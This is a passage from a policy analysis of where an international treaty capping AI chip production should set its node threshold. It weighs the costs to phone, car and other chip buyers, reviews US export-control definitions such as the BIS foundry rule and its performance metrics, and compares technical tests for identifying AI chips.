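The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, drawing over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, about 35 million would be added in 2026. The uncapped supply would thus be about half of these additions under a 5 nm line, a fifth under a 7 nm line and less than a tenth under a 16 nm line.

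At this scale, the other inputs do limit production. Samsung's sales to China imply a price of about $200 per HBM stack, so 211 million stacks would cost $42 billion, more than the entire HBM market in 2025. Packaging 53 million V100-class chips would take about 147,000 wafers a month, slightly more than the capacity TSMC expects to have for all customers at the end of 2026. The chips would also need more electricity than all the AI chips installed at the start of 2026.

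Setting the line at 5 nm is therefore a poor choice for this aim too. If a cap held 5 nm production at today's level, 7 nm fabs could still add half as much again, and frontier developers could tolerate the power those chips use per operation. The cap would also miss Huawei's chips, which are already good enough for training runs far larger than GPT-4's.

A 7 nm line would probably be enough to slow the frontier, provided that the treaty also limited HBM. Without that limit, the memory and packaging freed by the cap could go to 16 nm class chips, and a better design like the simulated G5 could quadruple the compute each wafer supplies. Moving the line to 16 nm would guard against that, but the treaty would have to cover many more fabs. For a quota lasting only a few years, the HBM limit looks like the less burdensome protection. A ten-year treaty would have less reason to rely on it, because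 designers would have time to make bonded ordinary memory work in place of HBM.

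## Pricing the cost to phones, cars and other chip users

Moving the line from 5 nm to 16 nm extends the cap to fabs whose main business is unrelated to AI. How much their customers would lose depends on what the cap counts. A cap on every wafer at the capped nodes would directly reduce the supply of chips for phones and cars. Under a cap on AI chips alone, ordinary buyers would have to spend time on paperwork showing that their designs are not AI chips. They would also pay more wherever AI developers bid against them for capacity at uncapped fabs.

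### What each node makes besides AI chips

TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, so its catalogue is a good guide to who uses which node. Its 3 nm lines make the processors in Apple's newest phones and laptops, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*. TSMC counts its 4 nm processes in the 5 nm generation, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, so that category includes Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 as well as phone, PC and server processors. TSMC's annual report lists phones, home electronics and cars among the uses of its 7 nm and 6 nm processes. TSMC also uses these processes to make the processors in the PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X, some of AMD's server processors and many network chips.

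Chipmakers use the 16 nm class for car radar chips, radios for 4G and 5G equipment, and low-power chips for connected gadgets. They use 28 nm and 22 nm for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and television chips, phone display drivers, and microcontrollers, the small processors that control devices such as washing machines and car brakes. Rhodium Group reports that people in the industry call 28 nm the "forever node" because it is cheap and good enough for many automotive and industrial uses. Older nodes supply power and audio chips, and AI depends on them too. For example, TSMC has extended a 180 nm process to the 48-volt power systems that AI servers use.

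TSMC publishes the share of its wafer revenue that comes from each node. The 2026 figures for 7 nm and more advanced nodes come from The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026). The 2025 figures come from TSMC (2025) for the advanced nodes and from the investor site Zacks for the older ones. The last three 2026 figures are estimates that assume the older nodes kept their 2025 proportions while their combined share fell from 26% to 21%.

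| Node | Main products other than AI chips | Share of TSMC's wafer revenue, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 nm | Phone, tablet and laptop processors | 23% | 41% |
| 5 nm class | Phone, PC and server processors; some car computers | 37% | 28% |
| 7/6 nm | Game consoles, server processors, network chips | 14% | 10% |
| 16 nm class, with 20 nm | Car radar, cellular and base-station radios, connected gadgets | 7% | About 6% |
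| 28/22 nm | Wi-Fi, televisions, microcontrollers, screen drivers | 7% | About 6% |
| Older | Power, audio and sensor chips | 12% | About 10% |

A 5 nm line therefore covers 69% of TSMC's wafer revenue, a 7 nm line 79% and a 16 nm line about 85%, so even the narrowest line accounts for most of the commercial exposure. Revenue overstates the share of wafers covered, though, because advanced wafers cost much more. TrendForce (2026) cites an analyst's estimate that TSMC started 150,000 wafers a month at 3 nm in the first half of 2026 and would reach 180,000 early in the fourth quarter. TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers in the third quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). By that estimate, 3 nm accounted for a third of the revenue but only 10 to 12% of the wafers.

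No foundry publishes the share of each node that goes to AI chips, but two estimates bracket it for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers took about 12% of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers. AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens" percentage of TSMC's revenue, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's January call. If that means 18%, and all of it came from the 3 nm and 5 nm classes, which had about 60% of wafer revenue, AI chips took about 30% of those nodes by value. On either estimate, at least two-thirds of the business on the most advanced nodes came from other chips.

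AI's share is probably higher in 2026. High-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, up from 57% a year earlier, while phones fell from 30% to 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. The high-performance category includes ordinary PC and server processors, so its share is only an upper limit on AI's share.

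At 7 nm, how much AI chips compete with other chips for capacity depends on the country. Most designers of data-centre AI chips have left TSMC's 7 nm lines for newer ones, while at SMIC in China, Huawei's AI processors compete with phone processors for a few tens of thousands of wafers a month. AI chips in the 16 nm class are a small niche of specialised designs such as Groq's, and hardly any data-centre AI chips are made at 28 nm.

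### Lost output under a cap on every wafer

If a treaty cut all wafer output at the capped nodes by a tenth, moving the line from 5 nm to 7 nm would extend the cut to TSMC's 7 nm wafers. Sales of those wafers were at most $4.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (10% of TSMC's $46.7 billion revenue, some of which came from packaging and other services), or about $19 billion a year. A tenth of that is at most about $1.9 billion of wafers a year.

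Buyers would lose more than the $1.9 billion, because a wafer goes into products worth several times its price. With one defect in every 10 cm², a wafer holds about 178 working console processors of about 260 mm² each. Those chips would go into $89,000 of consoles at $500 each, nine and a half times Khan and Mann's figure of $9,346 for a 7 nm wafer. If the same ratio held for every lost wafer, the $1.9 billion would correspond to about $18 billion of finished goods a year. That overstates the harm, since people who can't buy a console will spend the money on something else.

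The ratio is much higher at 16 nm. A wafer holds about 2,170 working radar chips of 30 mm². If a car uses five, one wafer equips 434 cars, worth $13 million at $30,000 each. Khan and Mann price the wafer at $3,984. A treaty that took 16 nm wafers away at random could therefore delay production of cars worth thousands of times as much as the wafers.

A cap need not leave carmakers short of radar chips. The silicon in each chip costs less than $2, and a carmaker would pay ten times as much to keep an assembly line running. Even if every radar chip moved to 16 nm, putting five in each of the roughly 90 million vehicles built each year would take only about 17,000 wafers a month. TSMC alone probably makes between 80,000 and 220,000 a month in this class. The range is wide because Khazraee and colleagues' wafer price is almost three times Khan and Mann's. If fabs could sell the remaining wafers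 to the highest bidder, carmakers would get theirs and makers of cheap gadgets would absorb the cut. If the treaty assigned wafers by past purchases, some carmakers would probably come up short.

New manufacturing capacity could not quickly make up for a wafer cap. TSMC chairman C.C. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching volume production now takes five to seven years. Adding lines on an existing process is faster, but it can still take years if it needs a new building.

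### Checking every design under a cap on AI chips

A cap that counts only AI chips doesn't limit these wafers, but somebody has to confirm that each design on a capped line is not an AI chip. This estimate assumes that each check costs $100,000, enough for several weeks of work by a few engineers and lawyers. TSMC doesn't break down its 12,682 products by node. If a tenth of them were on 7 nm and more advanced nodes, checking them all once would cost about $127 million under a 7 nm line. If a third were on 16 nm and more advanced nodes, it would cost about $420 million under a 16 nm line. Even the larger amount is roughly a third of 1% of TSMC's 2025 revenue, which was about $120 billion. After the first round, inspectors would only have to check new designs.

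Delay could cost much more than paperwork. A 7 nm processor with sales of $1 billion a year and a 50% margin loses about $42 million of profit if it reaches the market a month late and its successor still arrives on time. With the same margin and delay, a 16 nm radio chip with sales of $60 million a year loses $2.5 million.

Inspectors could avoid most of this delay by checking designs while the fab makes the first chips. A wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced fab, and engineers then test the first chips before volume production starts. Car chips allow even more time. Customers first sent finished designs for TSMC's automotive 5 nm process in 2023, and some of those chips reached volume production in 2025, so a one-month check would fit within the two-year wait. Phone makers, who launch new models every year, have much less time to spare.

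The risk to confidentiality is harder to price. TSMC's staff registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and its customers give it designs that would be valuable to their rivals. An inspector would need to see much of a chip's design to tell whether it is an AI chip. Companies might well object to this disclosure more than to the fee, and a 16 nm line would cover many small firms that have never dealt with export controls.

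Moving the line from 5 nm to 7 nm adds less work at TSMC than it might seem, because the company is converting 5 nm tools to make 3 nm chips and shifts capacity among its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm lines, as Wei explained in the same call. Inspectors who covered only the two newer nodes would have to track tools and wafers moving between them and 7 nm, so covering all three may be simpler. Most of the extra burden would fall on SMIC and on 7 nm lines at other companies.

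### Higher prices at the uncapped nodes

Any cap on AI chips would lead AI developers to compete for uncapped wafers. Under a 7 nm line, they would turn to the 16 nm class. If a V100-class die were worth $1,000 to them, as supposed earlier, they could pay $44,000 for a wafer that now costs about $4,000. If their bids set the price for everyone, the cost of the silicon in a radar chip would rise from under $2 to about $20, adding roughly $90 to a car with five of them, or 0.3% of its price. The cost of a 20 mm² Wi-Fi chip would rise from about $1.20 to $13, an increase equal to almost a quarter of the price of a $50 smart-home device. Higher wafer prices would therefore hurt poorer buyers and makers of cheap electronics much more than carmakers.

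If the line were set at 16 nm, the same developers would turn to 28 nm. A V100 adapted to 28 nm would be 2.2 to 5.6 times slower, so if they paid in proportion to speed, they would offer $180 to $450 a die, or about $8,000 to $20,000 a wafer. SMIC's average price for a 300 mm wafer is about $2,270. If other buyers had to match the developers' offer, a 10 mm² microcontroller made at 28 nm would cost $0.80 to $2.60 more, and a car with 50 of them would cost $40 to $130 more.

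These are worst cases. Memory, packaging and electricity cost nearly as much for a slow chip as for a fast one, so developers would bid less than this at 28 nm. Other buyers would also face these costs only if developers wanted enough wafers to fill the fabs. That is plausible at 16 nm, where the 100,000 wafers a month in the earlier supply estimate would be between half and more than all of TSMC's output in the class. But HBM would probably run out before developers could use that many wafers. A limit on HBM would therefore also protect buyers of Wi-Fi and radar chips from being outbid, and the 7 nm line needs that limit anyway if the aim is to slow frontier AI.

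At the capped nodes, the price effect would go the other way. Going by the shares above, TSMC's revenue from phone chips was flat between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, at a little under $10 billion, while its revenue from high-performance computing grew by two-thirds. Weak demand for phones explains part of that, but phone makers also compete with AI developers for the same 3 nm lines. If a treaty froze AI chip production, phone makers would get wafers more easily.

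### What past shortages show

The 2021 shortage is the usual evidence for how much a lack of chips can cost. Carmakers cancelled orders when the pandemic began, and fabs gave the capacity to electronics companies. When car sales recovered, the carmakers had to wait behind them. A fire at a Renesas plant in Japan and a freeze in Texas made the shortage worse. In September 2021, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the industry would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year and lose $210 billion in revenue, or about $27,000 a vehicle. Some buyers got new cars without features such as heated seats, according to Rhodium Group.

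The estimate supports the radar arithmetic, since a missing part worth a few dollars can prevent a sale worth tens of thousands. But lost revenue overstates the loss to society. Prices rose, and General Motors reported record operating profit for 2021. The shortage was also sudden, whereas a treaty could give buyers a year or more of notice. And most of the missing chips came from nodes older than 28 nm, which all three lines leave uncapped. The shortage is therefore strong evidence against an abrupt limit on all wafers, including those from mature nodes, but only weak evidence against a cap on AI chips.

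The 2025 dispute over Nexperia involved even cheaper parts. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company, makes simple transistors and diodes, many of which cost a few cents or less. The Dutch government took control of the company's decisions at the end of September, and within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages about 70% of the company's products. By late October, Honda had halted a factory in Mexico for lack of parts. China began to grant exemptions in November.

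Wafers were never scarce during the Nexperia dispute, since the company makes most of them in Europe. The dispute shows how quickly a government can hurt foreign carmakers by withholding mature chips. China has about a third of the world's mature output, so it could do the same to countries that pressed it to accept a 7 nm line. That risk comes from a failed negotiation and would not apply to a cap that China had agreed to.

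In 2026 the shortage is in memory. Memory makers have shifted production to HBM, and Micron said in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers. Wei told analysts in July that rising component prices were hurting consumer electronics and other price-sensitive markets. AI demand is causing this shortage, so a cap on AI chips would relieve it.

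He said demand was strong for power chips and image sensors but "not that strong" for other mature-node products, although SMIC's fabs are nearly full. He also said TSMC was adding mature capacity, in Japan for image sensors and in Germany for cars and industry, whereas TrendForce reports that TSMC plans to cut it. If he is right, older nodes have some spare capacity to absorb displaced AI orders, at least outside China.

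### How the United States has weighed the same cost

The US government has repeatedly considered restricting mature chips from China and has mostly backed away because of the cost. Early in 2024 Thea Kendler, who then ran export administration at the Commerce Department, said there was no interest in extending export controls to mature chips. 3DTested's *US won't restrict exports of 'mature chips' to China*, which relies on a Nikkei interview, links the decision to the department's survey of more than 100 companies. Kendler said the survey was meant to make sure supply chains were resilient, and that controls should be as narrow as possible.

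In December 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the survey had found that two-thirds of American products with chips in them contained Chinese mature chips, and that half of the companies didn't know where their chips came from. A company that doesn't know which fab makes its chips can't say in advance whether a cap on all wafers would hurt it.

Most Chinese chips reach the United States inside other products, so a tariff on the chips themselves does little, as Rhodium Group explains. A tariff on the products would work better but would raise consumer prices. The Federation of American Scientists' *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips* argues that there is little political appetite for a ban because companies would pass the cost on to consumers, adding to inflation.

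USTR's tariff case against Chinese mature chips ended in a compromise. The rate is 0% until June 2027, and USTR must announce the next rate at least 30 days before it takes effect. Chinese chips are still subject to a 50% tariff from an earlier case. Congress went a little further with federal purchases, and from 2027 government agencies may not buy certain Chinese chips or products that contain them.

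The US sets its export-control line at 16/14 nm, which is some evidence that it would accept a treaty line there. That evidence is weaker than it seems because export controls mostly impose costs on Chinese buyers and the companies that sell to them, while a production cap would impose part of the cost on American phone and car buyers. The record suggests that governments accept such costs when they can defer or hide them.

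### Two claims about side effects

MIRI argues that monitoring AI chip production would have fairly small side effects. Some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used for phone chips, but inspectors can easily tell AI chips apart by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices. MIRI says this describes current chips and expects designs to change.

The claim holds up well at 5 nm and 3 nm. A phone processor also has matrix circuits, but it is about an eighth of the size of an H100's die and uses no HBM. Server processors are the main difficulty. Wei said that AI agents are bringing ordinary processors back into AI data centres. The same processors also run banks and websites, so capping them would affect everyone who uses cloud services, while exempting them would leave a small part of the AI supply uncapped.

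The claim is a little weaker at 7 nm. Console and gaming processors do fast arithmetic without HBM. The PlayStation 5's chip peaks at about 20 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a wafer of them has about a quarter of the peak speed of a wafer of A100s. Nobody would choose it for training if they could get an A100, but it is fast enough that inspectors could not ignore it.

In the 16 nm class, neither HBM nor matrix circuits reliably separate AI chips from other chips. TSMC lists "vision/voice AI products" among the uses of its 12 nm process, and these gadget chips have matrix circuits but no HBM. Tesla's 14 nm self-driving processor performs 72 trillion 8-bit operations a second on 260 mm², as fast per square millimetre as Google's first TPU. Groq's data-centre chip has no HBM either. TSMC has also begun production of 55 nm processors bonded directly to ordinary memory, a method it describes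 as suitable for AI chips, phones and cryptocurrency mining. A test based on HBM would therefore miss some AI chips, while one based on matrix circuits would block a good many chips for cars and cameras. A 16 nm line would need a better test to keep its side effects small.

Krueger makes the bold claim that undoing a decade of hardware progress would cost consumers little. Applied to every chip, his plan is roughly a ban on production at 7 nm and below, which would close the lines that bring in 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue. AI accelerators brought in less than a fifth of the company's revenue in 2025, so most of the loss would fall on other products.

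Removing the world's advanced chipmaking equipment would make it hard to produce enough phones, even though a phone from 2016 still does most of what people want. The iPhone 7's processor was a 16 nm chip of 125 mm², and a wafer holds about 446 working ones. Making one for each of the roughly 1.2 billion phones that people buy each year would take about 224,000 wafers a month. That is at least as much as TSMC's whole output in the 16 nm class, which would leave nothing for radar, Wi-Fi or laptops. Fabs could refit some of their 7 nm lines to make older chips, but that would take time and leave the advanced equipment in place.

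The cap would hurt server users more than phone users. AMD's largest server processor of 2017, made at 14 nm, has 32 cores and draws 180 W. Its 3 nm successor of 2024 has 192 cores and draws 500 W. Matching the newer chip's core count would take six of the older ones, drawing 1,080 W, and matching its performance would take more because each older core is slower. Banks, hospitals and shops would pay for the extra processors and power through their cloud bills.

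A reader of Krueger's post asked whether he meant to shut TSMC entirely, since he seemed to expect phones and laptops to stay in production. Closing the whole company would also shut its 28 nm and older lines, which make chips not used to train AI, such as those for cars, televisions and power supplies. Closing only the lines at 7 nm and more advanced nodes would spare those chips, but phone and server chips would have to move to 16 nm-class lines, which don't have enough capacity for them.

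## Writing the line into a rule that can be tested

A treaty that capped AI chips from "7 nm and more advanced" processes would let chipmakers decide which of their processes it covered, because they choose the names. SMIC calls its 7 nm-class processes N+1 and N+2. In 2021, Intel moved a process across the 7 nm boundary just by renaming it.

Comparing two companies' processes requires a measure of density, as Jones argues in *Intel Manufacturing Day* (2017). Node names were more informative in the 1990s, when, according to WikiChip, a full step between nodes shrank every length to about 0.7 of its old value, which halves the area, and a half step shrank lengths to about 0.9. FinFETs ended that pattern because a taller fin improves the transistor without making anything narrower. Current flows along both sides and the top of the fin, so the transistor's effective width is twice the fin's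 height plus its thickness.

Chipmakers still give half steps their own node numbers. TSMC's 12 nm process is an enhanced version of its 16 nm process, according to WikiChip's *16 nm*, and its 6 nm and 4 nm processes are likewise improved versions of 7 nm and 5 nm. Samsung's 8 nm is an improved 10 nm. A line at 7 nm would just exclude Samsung's 8 nm process, and a line at 5 nm would just exclude TSMC's 6 nm process.

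### What an inspector can measure

A laboratory can slice a finished chip and photograph the cut edge with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, but it shows directly whether the transistors have fins, how far apart the gates are, and how far apart the wires are on the tightest layer. One sample for each process is enough, and the laboratory doesn't need the manufacturer's help.

ASML, the lithography company, has used a formula that turns the two spacings into a node number:

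node number = 0.14 × (half the gate spacing × half the wire spacing)^0.67

TSMC's 16 nm process has gates every 90 nm and wires every 64 nm. With half of each spacing, the formula gives 0.14 × (45 × 32)^0.67, or 18.3. SemiWiki, an industry website, gives the same figure in its comparison of processes, *The 2016 Leading Edge Semiconductor Landscape*, and puts TSMC's 7 nm process at 9.5.

Another approach uses density. SemiWiki's *Leading Edge Logic* (2018) plots the stated nodes of Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries against D, the number of transistors in millions per square millimetre, and fits a curve:

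node number = 183.95 × D^(−0.706)

This formula gives TSMC's 7 nm process a node number of 7.3. Under either formula, then, a rule covering a "node number of 7 or less" would miss the best-known 7 nm process. Drafters can avoid this by choosing a reference process, such as TSMC's 7 nm process of 2018, and writing its measurements into the treaty.

Density is also the hardest of these properties to check on a finished chip. The A100 has 54 billion transistors on 826 mm², or 66 million per square millimetre, which the formula converts to 9.6 nm. The H100, a 5 nm class chip, comes out at 7.2 nm. Designers of fast processors spread their transistors out, so an inspector would have to measure the smallest standard circuits on the die instead of dividing the total transistor count by the die area.

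For each of four real processes, the table gives the narrowest of the three lines that would cover it. It compares their spacing and density with those of TSMC's 16 nm and 7 nm processes.

| | Intel 22 nm | TSMC 20 nm | Samsung 8 nm | Intel 10 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and wire spacing (nm) | 90 and 80 | 90 and 64 | 64 and 44 | 54 and 36 |
| Node number from spacing | 21.2 | 18.3 | 11.3 | 8.8 |
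| Node number from density | 24.4 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 6.8 |
| Transistor | FinFET | Planar | FinFET | FinFET |
| Line by name | None | None | 16 nm | 16 nm, or 7 nm since the renaming |
| Line by spacing | None | 16 nm | 16 nm | 7 nm |
| Line by density | None | None | 16 nm | 7 nm |
| Line by transistor type | 16 nm | None | 16 nm | 16 nm |

When TSMC moved from 20 nm to 16 nm, it changed the transistor but kept the wire and gate spacing, so a spacing test can't tell the two processes apart. A test for fin-shaped transistors separates them but also covers Intel's 22 nm fabs. A 7 nm line covers Intel's 10 nm process whether the rule goes by measurement or by the new name, Intel 7.

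All four definitions leave Samsung's 8 nm process outside a 7 nm line, so the drafters would have to widen the line itself to close the gap that let Nvidia's A40 through. The two spacings multiply to 2,160 nm² for TSMC's 7 nm process and about 2,820 nm² for Samsung's 8 nm, so a limit of 3,000 nm² would cover both. It would also discourage fabs from spreading their wires slightly to escape the rule, because a 7 nm fab would have to widen both spacings by 18% and lose more than a quarter of its density.

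A 16 nm line is the easiest of the three to define, because the test is whether the transistors have fins. Lines at 7 nm and 5 nm both require someone to choose and defend a numerical threshold.

### The American definition

The United States had to solve the same drafting problem for its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, defines an advanced logic chip in its *Definitions of Terms* as one with a non-planar transistor, a node of "16/14 nanometers or less", or both. The definition was still in the regulations in August 2026.

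The American definition refers to a figure in the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems' *More Moore* (2016), an industry forecast, for the meaning of "16/14". *More Moore* reports that there is "not yet a consensus on the node naming" among manufacturers, and labels each generation by its gate and wire spacing instead. The numerical half of the definition therefore depends on names that manufacturers did not use consistently. In practice the non-planar half decides nearly every case, because manufacturers use fins, or newer designs in which the gate completely surrounds the channel, for almost everything at 16 nm and finer.

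American law has a second definition, for a different purpose. Under the CHIPS Act rules for subsidised companies, eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor* counts a logic chip as old technology if it is of the 28 nm generation or older, meaning a gate at least 28 nm long "for a planar transistor". The planar condition is essential because the first 16 nm class chips had gates around 30 nm long, so a rule based on gate length alone would group them with 28 nm chips.

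BIS also once replaced a node name with measurements and got them wrong. In 2022 it controlled ordinary memory (DRAM) with an "18 nm half-pitch" or finer. In December 2024 it replaced that label with the roadmap's measurements, a cell smaller than 0.0019 µm² or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Six weeks later it widened the thresholds to 0.0026 µm² and 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, because the roadmap's figures came from a theoretical model and some real 18 nm memory fell outside them. Treaty drafters should measure chips from the fabs they mean to cover before they set a threshold.

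### The foundry rule of January 2025

A node definition identifies the fab but not the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to connect the two in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually known as the foundry rule. Chinese buyers had been ordering AI processors through intermediaries that misstated what the chips could do. Foundries often couldn't tell, because some contracts bar them from analysing a customer's design file and performance is hard to read from the file. BIS therefore wanted tests that didn't depend on the customer's word. A foundry knows its own node, and it can work with the company that packages the chip to establish the transistor count.

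Under the rule, a foundry or packaging company that exports any logic chip from a 16/14 nm or non-planar process must start from the assumption that it is a restricted data-centre AI chip. There are three ways to overcome that assumption:

- An approved or authorised designer states the chip's performance, and the figures are below the limits. BIS listed 33 approved designers at the start, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and Tesla. Authorised designers are companies based in Taiwan or in certain countries that cooperate on export controls, with no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, which agree to let the foundry report their orders to BIS every quarter.
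- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and states that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies packages the chip and makes the same statement.

For a package without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. Read literally, the rule sets no higher limit for 2028, so the limit would return to 30 billion for that year. A closing paragraph of the published rule also mistakenly has foundries presume that chips *below* the limits are restricted, while BIS itself describes the presumption as covering chips above them. Either mistake would be a serious problem in an international text that took months to amend.

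BIS lets a foundry estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the highest density its process can reach. This overestimates the count, so if the result is under the limit, nobody has to look at the design. In a close case, the foundry can count the transistors by running standard software on the layout file. The total includes every die in the package made on a 16/14 nm or non-planar process, because BIS had found that a customer could order dies just under an earlier warning level of 50 billion transistors and have another company combine them.

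The rule's assumption about a chip matters only if exporting the chip requires a licence, and the worldwide licence requirement came from a separate measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS corrected the requirement in a February 2025 notice, then announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to BIS that this left it unclear whether a foundry could send unpackaged dies to an unapproved designer outside China without the checks. He said such exports had supplied Huawei with millions of dies, and asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied.

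BIS has since treated the rule as in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from April to 31 December 2026. A company that applies stays authorised for 180 days afterwards. Separately, a January rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows case-by-case licences for chips below set performance limits and requires applicants to certify facts about American supply and about foundry capacity at similar or more advanced nodes.

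### Adding a test on the chip

Under the American approach, the node determines which chips need closer review, and a chip test determines which of those are restricted. A cap could work the same way. With the line at 16 nm and no chip test, it would cover car radar chips. Adding a chip test would let the fab clear a 30 mm² radar chip by its area alone, without showing anyone the customer's design, because a chip that size has room for only about a billion transistors.

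BIS's performance tests use two quantities. *Total processing performance* (TPP) is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. *Performance density* is TPP divided by the die area in square millimetres. BIS applies its strictest controls to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the performance density is at least 5.92.

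| | Node | Transistors (billion) | TPP | Performance density | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro (phone) | 3 nm | 19 | 280 | 2.7 | No |
| Nvidia V100 (data centre) | 12 nm | 21 | 2,000 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Groq's first chip (data centre) | 14 nm | 27 | 6,000 | 8.3 | No |
| Nvidia A40 (data centre) | Samsung 8 nm | 28 | 2,400 | 3.8 | No |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 (gaming) | 5 nm class | 46 | 3,600 | 9.5 | No |
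| Nvidia H100 (data centre) | 5 nm class | 80 | 15,840 | 19.5 | Yes |

Transistor count is a poor test here. Of the first five chips, a limit of 30 billion catches only the gaming card and none of the three data-centre processors. The largest die a lithography machine can print holds about 30 billion transistors at 12 nm (830 mm² × 36 million per mm²), so practically every single-die chip in the 16 nm class is below the limit. That matters little to the United States, whose performance limits don't restrict a V100 either, but it would matter a great deal for a treaty with a 16 nm line. The limit also catches ordinary products, such as server processors and some laptop chips. Apple's M1 Pro of 2021 has 33.7 billion transistors and falls outside the American rule mainly because Apple is an approved designer.

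TPP separates phones and laptops from AI chips by a wide margin, but it works less well for gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 5070, a mid-range card, has a TPP of about 1,900, almost the same as a V100's 2,000, so a threshold can't reliably separate them. Car computers are also getting close to AI chips. Nvidia advertises 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for Thor, its processor for self-driving cars, which gives a TPP of 8,000. If that figure depends on skipping zeros, which BIS's formula doesn't allow, the TPP is about half that.

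BIS exempts a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. This exempts the RTX 5080 but not the RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,300. But the A40 and Nvidia's RTX 3090 gaming card use the same processor, so a test of intent would treat identical dies differently. It also wouldn't restrict how buyers use the cards. On the assumptions used for the V100, 35% utilisation for 100 days, a 10^24 FLOP run needs about 1,470 RTX 5080s. Their slower links would raise that number, perhaps by a lot, but a treaty meant to stop such runs can't exempt these cards.

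Performance density helps stop designers from evading a limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If a designer cut an H100 into ten separately packaged chips, each would have a TPP of 1,584, just under BIS's floor of 1,600, and about 8 billion transistors, but its performance density would still be 19.5. Performance density is a poor test on its own, because a phone processor scores higher than a V100. BIS's version also counts only the area of non-planar dies, so a 28 nm chip has a counted area of zero and no performance density.

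A test for HBM flags few ordinary products, mainly some supercomputer processors and network chips, plus a few gaming cards that AMD sold between 2015 and 2019. It misses Groq's chip, the A40 and every gaming card now on sale. BIS has a better version in its separate control on memory, which defines HBM as DRAM that supplies more than 2 GB a second per square millimetre, whether or not it follows the industry standard. Each V100 stack reaches about 2.4, and the memory chips on an RTX 5080 about 0.7. Ordinary memory bonded to a processor, the method Tam and colleagues used for Sunrise, reaches about 16, so a test with this definition would cover the main way of designing around an HBM control.

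MIRI's draft treaty doesn't settle on any of these tests. In Article II of the version on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, which accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers, the definition of an AI chip may also extend to hardware built for other uses if developers can repurpose it effectively. That could cover most gaming cards. In an online discussion, one of the people who worked on the draft said the team had largely left the definition to the treaty's technical body, and that their own views on it were weak. This person expected the treaty to control the desktop GPUs that Nvidia sells for AI work, and thought banning the best consumer GPUs would be "not so bad", but that banning ordinary laptops would be very costly or impossible. On that view, TPP is the right main test because it separates gaming cards from laptops.

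### Lines drawn on something other than a node

The notes on chip production at If Anyone Builds It suggest monitoring HBM, logic dies, packaging and EUV machines together. A treaty could instead set its limit on one of these and leave out the process node.

Limiting HBM output would mean watching a handful of factories, and the limit would apply to AI chips from any node, though it would miss designs without HBM. If the limit counted stacks, it would also loosen over time. A V100 performs about 31 trillion 16-bit operations a second per stack, an H100 about 198 trillion for each of its five working stacks, and a Blackwell GPU about 310 trillion, so the same number of stacks could support ten times the compute after a few generations of chips.

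A limit on advanced packaging would have similar gaps, since Groq's chip and gaming cards don't need it. Packaging is also a less certain chokepoint, because American regulators' first list of approved packaging companies had 24 names. Few of those companies can join HBM to a large processor in volume, though. The limit would also affect ordinary products, including Apple's largest desktop processors.

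EUV machines are the easiest to count, because one company makes them all. A limit on them would work roughly like a 5 nm line, and would also miss the 7 nm chips that SMIC makes without EUV. Phone and memory makers use the machines too, so the limit would restrict much more than AI chips. MIRI's notes give a good reason to control equipment anyway. AI chips last only a few years, while a fab can make them for many years, and a country might join the treaty, build a chip industry and then leave. The draft therefore includes a presumption that governments will approve sales of AI chips between members, but no such presumption for equipment.

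Equipment could also define a covered fab at older nodes. The US export rules control DUV machines that can print features of 45 nm or less, using the same formula of 0.25 × wavelength ÷ NA, and that align one layer with another to within 2.4 nm. The best water-immersion machines reach 36 nm, and dry ones can't get below 48 nm. The alignment limit restricts the rule to machines accurate enough for multi-patterning. An inspector can check a model number in minutes, much faster than slicing chips. But some 28 nm fabs own machines this good, so the test would cover them whatever they make.

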